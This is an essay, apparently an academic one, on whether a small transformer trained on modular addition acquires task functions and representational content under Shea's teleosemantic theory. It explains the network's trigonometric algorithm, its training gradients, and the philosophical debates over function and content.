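# Training objectives and the content of arithmetic features in neural networks

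## How a small network learns to add, and what its features might represent

A neural network computes its output from its input through many multiplications and additions. It learns the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, from training examples. The intermediate results make up the network's activity, and researchers often find patterns in this activity that vary with some property of the input or output. They call such a pattern a feature. Many also treat a feature as a representation, meaning that it stands for the property much as a word stands for a thing. What a representation stands for is its content, and having content allows a representation to be correct or incorrect. For example, the belief that today is Tuesday is false on a Wednesday.

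Philosophers of mind have long asked where the content of representations comes from. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, calls this the "content question" and notes that it has no agreed answer. According to one family of answers, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because of natural selection or learning. Networks that have learned to add small whole numbers are a good test of these answers because their training is simple enough to write down in full and researchers have traced their internal computations almost step by step.

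### The task and the training

Addition modulo p is ordinary addition followed by taking the remainder after division by p. A clock face does this with p = 12, as Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Clock and the Pizza*, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. With p = 113, the possible remainders, or residues, are the whole numbers 0 to 112. The answer to 50 + 70 is then 7, because 120 leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 113. The network receives two symbols, a and b, and produces one, which is correct when it equals (a + b) mod 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and 113 of them have the answer 7.

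The fullest study of such a network is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). They used a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer. They trained it on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Each symbol enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 numbers that are all 0 except for a single 1, whose position (the token index) identifies the symbol. Any two of these lists differ in exactly two places, so the vector for 50 is no closer to the vector for 51 than to the vector for 3. The numerals are the experimenters' labels for the positions.

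The network outputs 113 scores, one for each possible symbol. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct symbol. For the inputs 50 and 70, the correct symbol is 7. A network that spreads its probability evenly gives 7 a probability of 1/113, for a loss of about 4.73. If 7 gets half the probability, the loss is 0.69, and as its probability approaches 1, the loss approaches 0. The loss doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong symbols, so putting it on 8 gives the same loss as putting it on 90.

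Gradient descent lowers this loss. It works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Nanda and colleagues ran 40,000 rounds of a standard variant on the whole training set, and added weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero. The right answers were the only information about addition in this training. The network still got almost every unseen pair right, though only long after it had fitted the training pairs, so it had learned something more general than a lookup table.

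### The trigonometric method

Nanda and colleagues then found that the network treats its two symbols as positions on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. Full turns don't change a position on the circle, just as adding multiples of 113 doesn't change the remainder. For a whole number k, called the frequency, the number t sits k × t steps around the circle, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. In radians, the angle is wt, with w = 2πk/113.

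The embedding, the network's first table of weights, converts symbol a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of its point on the circle, and does the same for b. In the main network of the study it does so at six frequencies, of which later stages make real use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Other training runs settle on other frequencies. Next come the attention layer, which brings the information about a and b together in one place, and a layer of 512 neurons (the MLP layer). Between them they combine the coordinates according to two identities from school trigonometry:

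cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last table of weights gives each candidate answer c a score by a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, and here that happens exactly when c = (a + b) mod 113.

At frequency 14, the number 50 is at 700 steps, or six full turns and 22 steps, and the number 70 is at 980 steps, or eight turns and 76 steps. Their angles add up to 98 steps, which is also the position of 7, since 14 × 7 = 98. The operands' cosines are 0.34 and −0.47 and their sines are 0.94 and −0.88, so the first identity gives about 0.67, the cosine at 98 steps. The candidate 7 therefore gets the top score of 1, but the candidate 15 is only one step away, at 97, and scores 0.998. One frequency only narrows the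 answer to 7 or numbers close to a multiple of eight away from it, so the network adds the scores from several frequencies. With equal weight on all five, 7 scores 5 in total and 15 scores about 1.4.

Two kinds of evidence support this account. First, the network's readout uses the neurons' activity along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, and in each direction more than 90% of the variation follows cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Second, Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. When they kept only those ten directions, the loss fell by half, and when they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, worse than uniform guessing. These interventions show that the network's answers depend on the features, which a correlation alone could not establish.

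Zhong and colleagues, working with p = 59, found that networks with a fixed attention pattern tend towards a variant they named Pizza (the version above is the Clock). A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle and gets the answer from the direction of the midpoint. Its scores include an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is 1 when the operands are equal and close to 0 when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. At frequency 14, 50 and 70 are almost opposite and the factor is 0.07, so the signal from 50 + 70 is about one-fourteenth as strong as the signal from 60 + 60, although both sums make 7. Other frequencies compensate (at 35 the factor is 0.82). When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores with the extra factor and 75% without it.

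Despite this difference, Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm at a more abstract level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes each neuron in both as responding to a set of roughly evenly spaced residues, such as 7, 15, 23 and so on in the example. Several such sets together determine the answer, much as the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 determine any whole number below 15.

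### Four candidate contents

Descriptions of these networks tend to assume, without argument, that they represent numbers and sums. Nanda and colleagues write that directions in the neurons' activity "represent" the cosine of w(a + b), and a survey by philosophers, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), describes the algorithm as "representing numbers as rotations". That may be right, but the measurements do not establish it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to the word "feature", which researchers use for both the vehicle (the internal pattern that does the representing) and the content (the condition it represents). In the adding network, the vehicles are well known, but there are at least four candidates for their contents.

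| Candidate content | For 50 + 70 | Where it is a live candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Operand token | the symbol with index 50 is in first place | embedding |
| Operand residue | the first operand is the number 50 | embedding |
| Sum | the operands add up to 7, modulo 113 | combined directions in the MLP layer; output scores |
| Output token | the symbol with index 7 is the one to produce | combined directions in the MLP layer; output scores |

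Correlation does some of the sorting. A feature in the embedding of a cannot stand for the sum, because it does not vary with b: given only that a is 50, all 113 sums remain equally likely. In the ten directions the position reverses, at least in a Clock network. There 50 + 70 and 60 + 60 produce nearly the same activity, so neither operand is a good candidate any longer. (An ordinary total of 120 is no candidate either, since the cosines are the same for 120 as for 7.)

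The stages are less cleanly separated than the table implies. Most single neurons in the MLP layer mix terms for the separate operands with terms for the sum, and only the combined directions come close to isolating the sum. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, proved that even the output scores of an idealised two-layer network retain some information about the operands. Besides the peak at a + b, there are two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b, so 50 and 70 produce false peaks at 100 and 27. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, studied a similar network with p = 29, using a method that compares how the output for different inputs responds to small changes in the weights. One group of the directions she found matched features of the separate operands almost perfectly. The next group matched features of the sum a +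 b and of the difference a − b, but the difference features largely cancel out before the answer. If tracking a property were enough to represent it, the network would also represent differences, even though they serve no purpose.

Correlation cannot decide between the members of either pair. The symbol with index 50 is present exactly when the operand is the number 50, so any statistic that links a feature to one links it just as strongly to the other. The same is true of a sum of 7 and an output that ought to be the symbol 7. Intervening on the network does not settle the question either. If a researcher sets the ten directions to the values they take for a sum of 8 and the network answers 8, that result is equally expected whether the directions represent the fact that the sum is 8 or an instruction to produce the symbol 8.

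The circle shows that the network encodes its symbols to suit the operation, and the arrangement changes with the task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 arranges the symbols by their discrete logarithms, the powers to which a fixed number must be raised to produce them, which turns multiplication into addition. Because angles on a circle add, the circle may also look like evidence that the network represents numbers rather than bare symbols. Whether an arrangement that suits addition therefore represents numbers depends on what one thinks content is, and no further measurement of the circle will decide that.

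Philosophers have discussed an older version of this problem, which arises for the crude causal theory of content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) formulates it, this theory holds that a state represents that an F is present if and only if the cause of that state, whenever it occurs, is the presence of an F. If a small fox sometimes triggers a belief about a cat, the theory implies that the belief is about cats or small foxes, and so was never mistaken. Likewise, if a fault made the adding network treat 50 + 71 as it treats 50 + 70, the feature's content would widen to include the new pair, and the feature would not misrepresent anything.

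Fred Dretske's remedy was to distinguish what a state indicates from what it has the function of indicating, because a thing can fail at its function. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses his own example of bacteria containing tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment without oxygen, where they thrive. The distinction doesn't settle whether the magnets have the function of indicating the sediment or of indicating north, because selection for one was also selection for the other. A symbol and the number it labels are at least as hard to distinguish in this way.

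Shea's theory is a more detailed attempt to use function to determine what a state represents. Very roughly, evolution, learning or a designer gives a system its tasks, and an internal state represents the condition whose relation to that state explains how the system performs them. What a feature in the adding network represents would then depend on the network's task, and on whether the feature's relation to a symbol or to a number explains the network's success.

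Does gradient descent on a list of right answers give a network a task in Shea's sense, or does it only produce a device that people use for a task of their own? If the network does have a task, does that task make the features in the MLP layer represent the sum, rather than just the symbol to produce?

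## Whether gradient descent gives a network a task function

In Shea's theory, the features of an adding network have content only if the network has what he calls a task function. To have one, a system must reliably produce some outcome in varied circumstances, and it must do so because of its history or because someone designed it to.

### Shea's definitions

Shea starts from behaviour that looks aimed at something. A squirrel raiding a bird feeder loses its balance in the wind, recovers, gets past the collar meant to keep it out and reaches the nuts. In human reaching, his better-studied example, if an experimenter secretly moves the target while a person's arm is on its way, the hand changes course and still lands on it. Shea calls an output of a system a robust outcome function if the system produces it in response to many different inputs and still produces it when the relevant external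 conditions vary. An output can be a movement, an action or a consequence of an action.

A system can qualify without varying its means. A plant that scatters its seeds in every direction can qualify if several cues about the season trigger the scattering, because some seeds then reach a gap in the forest wherever the gap is. A ball that shakes itself all the time does not qualify, even though it will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, because nothing around it affects whether or how it shakes.

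The other half of the definition concerns why the system produces the outcome. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there and S is there because it does F. Shea keeps the idea that past consequences can explain present behaviour, but he finds the formula too broad. It would make poisoning people a function of a leaking gas hose that goes on leaking because its gas poisons everyone who comes close enough to mend it. He therefore lists the processes that count. F is a stabilized function of S if one of the following has systematically stabilized the production of F:

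- evolution, where producing F has contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce it;
- learning, where producing F has contributed through learning to S's disposition to produce it;
- persistence, where S is an organism and producing F has contributed directly to its survival.

On Shea's account, a behaviour can get a function from natural selection, from learning or from helping the organism survive, and often all three apply. Returning to hidden food helped a mountain chickadee's ancestors to reproduce, and it has also rewarded the bird itself and kept it alive. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of its own brain gains nothing for its survival or its offspring, but on this account it still acquires a new function through learning. For a single trained network, learning is the only one of the three that could supply a function.

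Shea adds deliberate design as an alternative to history. An engineer could build a robot that finds a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up, and no feedback could have stabilized that outcome. So on the complete definition, F is a task function of S if F is a robust outcome function of S and either F is a stabilized function of S or someone intentionally designed S to produce F. The design route does not explain where content originally comes from. What an engineer designed a system to do depends on what the engineer had in mind, so any content that rests on design derives from content that a person's thoughts already had. Shea includes design for completeness and then sets it aside.

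### Whether the network's answers are robust

In the network for addition modulo 113, F could be the output of the symbol 7, which the network produces for 113 different pairs of input symbols. Shea groups inputs that differ only slightly into one type. If a mechanism reacts at 20°C and also at 19.5°C and 20.5°C, he counts these as one type of input with some tolerance around it, whereas a rise in light levels that set off the same reaction would be a second type. By this standard the 113 pairs are clearly different types. For each first symbol, only one second symbol gives 7, so no two of the pairs have the same symbol in the same place. For example, the one-hot vectors for 50 + 70 and 51 + 69 have no active position in common, and no tolerance around one could include the other.

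Shea uses a rifle's firing pin, an example from the philosopher William Ramsey, to show why the input requirement matters. A finger pulls the trigger, the trigger releases the pin, and the pin ignites the charge that fires the bullet. Saying that the pin's movement represents the pull of the finger only relabels the mechanics, because every step in the chain corresponds to exactly one step before it. A robust outcome is different because many distinct inputs lead to it, and a description that follows each input separately misses what they have in common.

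A network with a single input, trained to repeat whatever symbol it receives, would be the firing pin's counterpart, since only a 7 would lead to a 7. In the adder, however, 113 input pairs lead to each output, and in a Clock network the ten directions in the neurons' activity take nearly the same values for all 113.

A lookup table with 12,769 rows would also pass this test, because robustness is defined by a system's outputs, not its internal workings. Shea accepts this consequence, allowing in reply to a critic that a frog without a working brain, which can still wipe irritants off various parts of its skin, probably has a robust outcome function. But if a bundle of direct circuits does the wiping, the frog achieves robustness without representation. Having a task function is therefore only a first step towards having content.

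The requirement of varied external conditions is harder to meet. Shea counts a condition as relevant if it would affect the system's ability to achieve the outcome or the outcome's chance of success. The squirrel has to cope with wind, and the reaching arm with a moving target. The adder receives two symbols and returns 113 scores, with no disturbance in between to overcome. The right answer depends only on the pair of symbols. Someone could reply that the pair is itself the external condition, and Shea does allow starting conditions and later disturbances to be treated as one complex condition. But then the second requirement adds nothing to the first.

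A related difficulty is whether the adder's inputs indicate anything beyond themselves. Shea describes a plant that closes its flowers when the temperature falls. With that one cue, he says, closing in the evening is an evolutionary function of the plant but is not robust enough to be a task function. If the plant also responds to fading light, it can detect evening in two ways, and closing its flowers becomes a very simple task function. The adder's two symbols are not like temperature and light, because one symbol alone gives no information about the answer. The 113 pairs with the same answer do resemble 113 cues, but the plant's cues indicate evening, which arrives whether or not the plant detects it. The pairs indicate nothing comparable unless one already takes the symbols to stand for numbers.

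This matters because Shea expects a representing system to have at least some task functions that concern things beyond its own surface. He denies representation to a seedling that uses gravity to grow upwards towards sunlight, because its output depends only on intrinsic properties of what it senses. A strict reader of Shea would deny representation to the adder for the same reason.

Shea's own example of a trained network does not raise the problem, because the network acts on objects in the world. ALCOVE, which John Kruschke published in 1992, learns to sort items into categories by features such as brightness and size. Shea supposes that someone has trained it to put objects into boxes, and concludes that putting an object of category A into box A is a task function of the trained system. The adder could also act on the world, for example by setting the hand of a dial with 113 positions,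 given a starting position and a number of steps. The hand's ending up in the right place would then be an outcome in the world.

Shea says that robustness comes in degrees, and he admits that one of his examples, a toy vehicle that drives along a line to a charging point, has little of it. The bare adder has less. It easily meets the input requirement, but it meets the requirement of external conditions only on a generous reading. Anyone who insists on outcomes at a distance should deny it a task function until someone connects it to something. If it passes, or if someone has connected it to the dial, the remaining question is whether its training counts as a stabilizing history.

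### What the gradient responds to

Shea thinks that training does give a network a task function. He writes that training in ALCOVE replaces the weight configurations that tend to produce incorrect behaviour and stabilizes those that produce correct behaviour. For the adder, we can check what the training signal depends on.

Write z_c for the score of candidate c, p_c for its probability after the softmax, and y for the correct symbol. The loss is then

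L = −ln p_y = −z_y + ln(sum of e^(z_j) over all candidates j)

Differentiating this with respect to the score of any candidate c gives

∂L/∂z_c = p_c − t_c

where t_c is 1 for the correct symbol and 0 for all the others. The gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the target. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it raises the score of the correct symbol and lowers the rest. For 50 + 70, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the 112 wrong symbols, the values are as follows.

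| Probability of 7 | Loss | Gradient on the score of 7 | Gradient on each wrong score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/113 (about 0.009) | 4.73 | −0.99 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.5 | 0.0045 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00009 |

Every weight in the network receives its correction through these numbers. The effect of a weight on the loss is its effect on each score multiplied by the gradient on that score, added up over the 113 scores. A pair that the network already answers with near certainty therefore contributes almost nothing, and the large corrections come from pairs it gets wrong. (The variant of gradient descent that Nanda and colleagues used rescales the steps, but these errors are still its only source of information about the answers.)

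This seems hard to reconcile with the learning clause in Shea's definition, which requires that *producing F* has contributed to the disposition to produce F. A pigeon that pecks a button and gets food has produced the behaviour that the food strengthens. The adder, however, receives its strongest corrections when it has hardly produced F. At the start of training, it gives the correct symbol a probability below 1%, and the training program never picks a symbol as the network's answer, since it computes the loss directly from the probabilities.

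One of Shea's two provisions for learning that does not simply repeat past successes concerns near misses. An outcome close to F along some relevant dimension can make F more likely next time, and where an outcome comes in degrees, like an amount of juice, an animal may shape its behaviour to get more of it. For the adder, the relevant dimension could be the probability of the correct symbol, which comes in degrees. It cannot be numerical closeness, because the loss treats all wrong symbols alike. The fit is loose, though, because in Shea's cases the near outcome reinforces the behaviour, whereas in the adder a closer outcome produces a smaller gradient.

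Shea's provision for negative reinforcement fits gradient descent much better. A rat forced to swim in a pool with a submerged platform learns to find the platform sooner. Shea says that reaching the platform is the stabilized function, and that the unpleasantness of not reaching it is the feedback that makes it so. His definition includes dispositions that are stable because acting contrary to the function F has bad consequences. The adder acts contrary to F when it gives probability to symbols other than 7, and training then corrects it in proportion to the misplaced probability. Shea's main example of learning also depends on error. People who put on prism goggles that shift their view by 15 degrees at first miss a target by nearly that much, but over a series of trials their misses retune their reaching until they hit it again. If learning from mistakes conferred no functions, neither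 their reaching nor the adder's output would have one.

Learning from success and learning from error also differ less than they seem to. Suppose the training program drew one symbol at random, according to the network's probabilities, and changed the weights only when the draw was correct. The standard rule for learning from such a reward raises the drawn symbol's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other symbol's score in proportion to that symbol's probability. This is the same change as in the table, except that it happens only after a success, which at the start means about once in 113 draws. For any one pair, a pigeon-like learner would on average receive the same correction as the adder, multiplied by its current chance of being right. It would learn more slowly and give more weight to pairs it already answers well, but it is hard to see why the slower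 procedure should confer a function that the faster one does not.

Weight decay adds a literal kind of stabilization. It shrinks the weights, which flattens the scores and lowers the probability of 7. As that probability falls, the gradient on 7's score grows and pushes the score back up. Late in training, the network keeps answering 7 because training corrects any drift away from that answer.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on only 30% of the pairs, so its training included about 34 of the 113 pairs that make 7 and left out the other 79. If the output is described narrowly, as answering 7 to a particular pair, it has no training history for most of these pairs. Only a broader type of output, one that covers trained and untrained pairs alike, can have been stabilized for all of them. Shea's functions do attach to types of output, so this is no objection to his account, but it means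 that whether training gave the network a task function depends on how one describes what the network was doing when training corrected it.

### Learning without selection

Many philosophers who explain content by function, including David Papineau, hold that functions come from selection. If only selection conferred functions, the history of consequences that training leaves behind would not be enough to give a network a function. Kingsbury's *Learning and Selection* (2008) argues that some learning processes are selection processes but many are not, so beliefs cannot get their functions from learning in general.

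Kingsbury adapts an account by David Hull and colleagues, in which selection is repeated copying with variation, and some variants leave more copies than others because of how they interact with the environment. Copying is essential. Waves on a beach grind soft rocks into sand sooner than hard ones, but nobody would say that a surviving rock is hard in order to withstand the waves, because the waves have only sorted the rocks. If rocks had offspring that inherited their hardness, a later rock's hardness could have a function. Kingsbury grants that the pigeon's case is selection, because pecks at the button multiply while the bird's other movements become rarer. But when someone considers two hypotheses and drops one, the other merely persists and isn't copied.

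Gradient descent fails this test because it lacks variation, although it does involve copying. Kingsbury proposes three necessary conditions for B to be a copy or descendant of A: they share some properties, A causes B to exist, and B would lack some of the shared properties if A had lacked them. Each new setting of the weights meets all three with respect to the setting before it. But there is only one network, each setting has exactly one successor, and the gradient determines the direction of change without any trial of alternatives, so no rival setting exists that could leave fewer descendants. A developer who copied the weights many times, altered the copies at random and kept copying the most accurate ones would satisfy Kingsbury's account, but the experiments on modular addition did not use this procedure.

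Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, answer Kingsbury by dropping the requirement that a trait be copied to have a function. The selected effects theory says that a trait's function is whatever it was selected for, and Garson had already defended a wider version of it. In the version he shares with Papineau, a trait's function is the effect that contributed in the past to its differential reproduction or to its differential persistence, meaning that it lasted longer than others in the same population. They imagine a rat in a place where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red, another to blue, and both connect to a third that triggers feeding. Only eating red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the connection from the red-sensitive neuron and eliminates the other. Neither connection had offspring, but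 on this account the surviving one now has the function of causing feeding.

To apply Garson and Papineau's theory to the adder, one would have to look inside it for a population, such as its frequencies. Modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies (k and 113 − k give the same cosines), and the main network that Nanda and colleagues studied came to rely on five. If frequencies compete during training, and some survive because they lower the loss, then on this theory the circuits for the surviving frequencies have the function of contributing to right answers. This function would belong to parts of the network, whereas Shea's task functions belong to the whole. One worry is that the theory is too liberal, since hard rocks outlast soft ones and their hardness might then count as having a function. Garson and Papineau qualify their formula and defend it against this charge.

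Shea does not need to settle any of this, because his learning clause is separate from his evolutionary clause and does not claim that learning is a form of selection. It requires that past outputs had consequences, through learning, that explain the present disposition. The adder's training meets this requirement. If every answer in the table had been shifted up by one, so that the answer for 50 + 70 was 8, the same procedure would have produced a network that answers 8.

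A history of consequences is not sufficient on its own, as the gas hose example showed. The history has to come from feedback-based learning, which Shea declines to define, deferring to how the behavioural sciences use the term. He does exclude some learning, such as picking up a behaviour by watching others, and this exclusion will matter for networks trained on text. Training on a table of answers arguably counts as feedback, because the size and direction of each correction depend on the network's own output. Shea evidently thinks it counts, since ALCOVE would otherwise have no task functions, but his reason for the list was that these processes tend to occur together with robust outcomes in living things. He leaves it to his examples to show whether gradient descent belongs on the list for the same reason or only by analogy.

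### Training and design

A more common reason to doubt that a trained network has tasks of its own is that an engineer set up the training. The engineer wrote out the table of sums, chose the cross-entropy loss and wrote the program that adjusts the weights, all to get a network that adds. The adder then has a task function by design, and its content, if it has any, derives from what the engineer intended.

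However, the two routes are compatible, and an engineer's involvement does not rule out the learning route. Laboratory monkeys learn to move their eyes to particular places because an experimenter decides which places will earn juice. A child learns to clap because a parent smiles, and Shea says that making the parent smile becomes a function of the clapping. In both cases other people's intentions help cause the feedback, but the function depends on the feedback having shaped the learner. Shea also holds that an explanation by stabilization need not explain why a certain outcome, such as money, reinforces behaviour in the first place. By the same reasoning, the programmer's role helps explain why the loss changed the weights, which is a separate question from whether it changed them.

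The learning route is not just the design route under another name, because a mistake in the table could make the two give different verdicts. Suppose the engineer wants addition, but a copying error gives every pair whose sum is 7 the answer 8, and training drives the network to answer 8 for those pairs. When the network answers 8 to 50 + 70, it fails at the task it has by design, which is to answer 7, but succeeds at the task it has by learning, which is to answer 8. Shea expects such conflicts. Someone could use a glow worm as a switch that turns on the heating when it gets dark, and the function this design gives the worm has nothing to do with its evolved functions.

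Which route one accepts depends partly on how learning gives behaviour a function, a question that also arises for animals. Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who explains content by function, holds that learned behaviours get their functions from the function evolution gave the mechanism that learned them. Applied to the adder, her view implies that the network's function comes from the function of the training program, which a person designed, so the content would be derived indirectly. Shea agrees that learned behaviours can inherit functions in this way, but he thinks that feedback also confers functions directly, whatever the learning mechanism is for. The adder has underived task functions only if he is right about feedback.

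Shea's definition does not address one difference between the pigeon and the adder. Food is good for a pigeon before any experimenter gets involved, but the adder is no better off when its loss is low. In defending his appeal to history, Shea says it connects success with what has benefited the system, though he calls this an intuition. If benefit were part of the definition, the adder would not meet it. But the definition mentions only the contribution to a disposition. In a later reply to Rupert, a critic of the book, Shea also treats success as purely descriptive, so that stabbing someone in the heart can be successful behaviour. It seems fair to hold him to the definition, which means accepting that a system can have a task even if succeeding at it does the system no good.

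### Identical weights without the history

Because function depends partly on history, two networks with exactly the same weights can have different task functions. Shea rejected defining function by what an outcome would contribute or is likely to contribute in future. Almost any outcome would be useful in some circumstances, if only through a chain of lucky accidents, so such a definition yields far too many functions. Future benefits also cannot explain why a system behaves as it does now. A definition based on what actually happened avoids both problems.

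Shea tests this requirement on systems that come about by chance, which philosophers call swamp systems after Donald Davidson's story of a man's exact duplicate created when lightning strikes a swamp. In Shea's version, an earthquake in an engineer's workshop throws together a copy of the toy vehicle, which drives along a bench and always stops at a certain place. Then a random event changes it so that it always stops somewhere else. According to Shea, nothing about the vehicle settles whether it has begun to fail or has acquired a new function at which it succeeds. If it had first recharged its batteries a few times at the original place, missing that place would now be a failure, because reaching it is part of why the vehicle is still running.

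The same reasoning sorts four adders with identical weights.

| Origin of the weights | Route to a task function | Status of any content |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the table of sums | learning, and design if an engineer wanted an adder | underived, if learning confers functions directly |
| An engineer calculates them from the trigonometric identities | design | derived |
| Someone copies them from a trained network | learning, if the copy and the original form one lineage | as for the trained network |
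| A random-number generator happens to produce them | none | none |

Researchers know the trigonometric method well enough to set an adder's weights by hand. Such a network would give the same answers as the trained one and have the same circles and ten directions. On Shea's theory its features could still have content, but only through the engineer's intentions. The copied network matters more in practice, because people normally run trained networks as copies. Shea allows the system S in his definitions to be a lineage as well as an individual, so he can credit a copy with the training of its original.

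A fault reveals the difference between the trained and the accidental adder. Suppose it makes both answer 8 to 50 + 70. The trained adder's answer is a mistake, because training stabilized a different output. The accidental adder now computes a slightly different table, but nothing makes the old table the correct one for it.

Shea qualifies the verdict that swamp systems lack functions by noting that they would soon acquire them once they began to interact with the world and learn. Whether an accidental adder would do so depends on the kind of learning. If it already gave the right answer with a probability of 0.9999 on every pair, the gradient on each correct score would be only −0.0001. Further training on the addition table would therefore correct it very little, which is a weak basis for a function. Weight decay would change this, because training would have to keep restoring what the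 decay removed. The adder cannot acquire a function through persistence, because it is not an organism.

### Whether history and robustness work together

In *Content without Function*, Robert Rupert (2021) objects to making content depend on a history of success. In his view, cognitive science aims to explain departures from a null hypothesis, such as the correlation between what people read and what they write afterwards, rather than success and failure. Many of its subjects, including delusions, priming and the reluctance to eat fudge shaped like faeces, have no obvious success condition, yet its explanations of them may still involve representations. On this approach, the accidental adder is as suitable for study as the trained one. Its answers depend strongly on its inputs, and the trigonometric account explains them, including the wrong ones, whatever the origin of the weights.

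Computing a mathematical function does not by itself give the adder success conditions. Rupert considers the defence that it might do so for any system, because a mathematical function has determinate right and wrong outputs. He doubts that this will work for human brains, whose processes are noisy and constantly shifting. That objection has little force against the adder, which computes one function almost perfectly. The defence still fails, because after the fault the network perfectly computes a different function. To call the 8 an error, one has to say which of the two functions the network is supposed to compute, and that cannot be determined from its present behaviour.

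In his reply, Shea distinguishes what cognitive science tries to explain from what makes behaviour count as a success. He accepts Rupert's examples as answers to the first question and offers task functions as an answer to the second. This meets the complaint that he has introduced value judgements without acknowledging them. It does not show that understanding an adder requires the notion of success, and he does not claim that it does. He compares representation to natural selection among moths. Predation alone may explain why there are more dark moths in a forest of dark trees, but natural selection is still taking place there.

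Another criticism concerns how the two halves of the definition fit together. Sánchez argues in *Robustness, exploitable relations and history* that the robustness requirement can be read in two ways, neither of which gives Shea what he needs. On a weak reading, any behaviour that natural selection has stabilized is robust, so the requirement rules nothing out. On a strong reading, which Sánchez finds in the example of the plant with two cues, a system is robust if it has more than one channel for tracking the same distant condition. This rules some cases out, but anyone can check it by examining how the system works, without asking about its past, so its history seems unnecessary.

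Shea told Sánchez in personal communication that robustness and stabilization are independent concepts that tend to occur together as a matter of natural law, and that robustness comes in degrees. Sánchez is not satisfied. A difference of degree is little help if the theory is to separate cases where representation explains something from cases where it does not, and a lawful connection between robustness and stabilization does not show that a task function requires both.

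Trained networks help Shea with part of this. The network that merely repeats its input symbol has as good a history of feedback as the adder, but only one input leads to each of its outputs, so the plain wording of the input requirement excludes it without any appeal to two channels. It is therefore easy to produce stabilization without robustness. The accidental adder has whatever robustness the trained one has but no history of feedback, and the fault shows that such a history would have supplied a difference between breaking down and doing something else. Each condition therefore contributes something to the account. The adder does not settle how much robustness is enough, so Sánchez's complaint about vagueness stands on that point. The adder qualifies on the weak reading but probably not on the strong one, because its two symbols are not two channels to the same fact.

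Sánchez's further argument, about content, applies to the adder even if it has a task function. Shea says that feedback would turn a system that was formed by chance and grabs passing objects into a genuine catcher, whose misses are failures. Sánchez asks what it would be supposed to catch. If nothing about the system already settled whether it was tracking apples or red spherical objects, rewarding its catches will not settle it, because every apple it caught was also red and spherical. Likewise, every correction towards the sum of 50 and 70 in the adder's training was also a correction towards the symbol with index 7.

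## What the modular-addition objective leaves undecided

Suppose that training on the addition table does give the network a task function, an outcome that the network produces robustly and that its training has stabilized. This alone does not give any feature a content. On Shea's theory, a feature represents a condition only if the relation between them directly explains how the network performs its task. Shea uses this requirement to single out one condition among the many that vary with the feature. For the adding network, the requirement would have to determine whether a feature represents the sum or the output token, and whether it represents a number or the symbol that labels it.

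### How a task selects a content

A state carries correlational information about a condition if the condition is more or less likely when the state occurs than in general. Shea calls this information exploitable when the change in probability has the same underlying reason across a range of cases. A tree with 42 rings is probably 42 years old for the same reason that a tree with two rings is probably two years old, so a person who has only examined saplings can extend the rule to old trees. But if a shade of green on meat comes from a harmful bacterium, and the same shade on leaves happens to come from a poison, someone who falls ill from the meat and then avoids the leaves is right only by accident.

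Almost every state carries exploitable information about many conditions, so Shea adds a further test. The state's correlation with a condition must directly help explain how the outcome became stable, or how the system produces it from many different inputs. The correlation's role is indirect, or mediated, if the explanation also needs a correlation between that condition and another one. Shea calls information that passes this test unmediated explanatory information, or UE information.

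The usual test case is a simplified frog. When a small dark object passes, a cell in the frog's retina fires and the tongue darts to the matching place. The firing correlates with both flies and small dark things, and the frog will also snap at a pellet on the end of a wire. Past frogs survived because they swallowed something nutritious. The size and colour of their prey help explain this only because small dark things near frogs are mostly flies. Shea concludes that the firing represents a fly at that place, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented the pellet as a fly.

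Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all make the frog's cell fire, and that all three causal relations are equally objective. One looks more direct only because the theorist has already described the task as getting nutrients. In her view, the choice reflects the theorist's preference for a transparent explanation, not a difference in the frog. Shea replies that "unmediated" concerns the causes of stabilization, and being black never caused a frog to survive. He compares the volume and mass of everyday objects, which tend to go together although only the mass tips the scales. On this more definite test, a condition qualifies if it helped cause the behaviour to stabilize. "Fly" and "flying nutritious object" both pass, and Shea accepts that the content of such a simple system is indeterminate between them.

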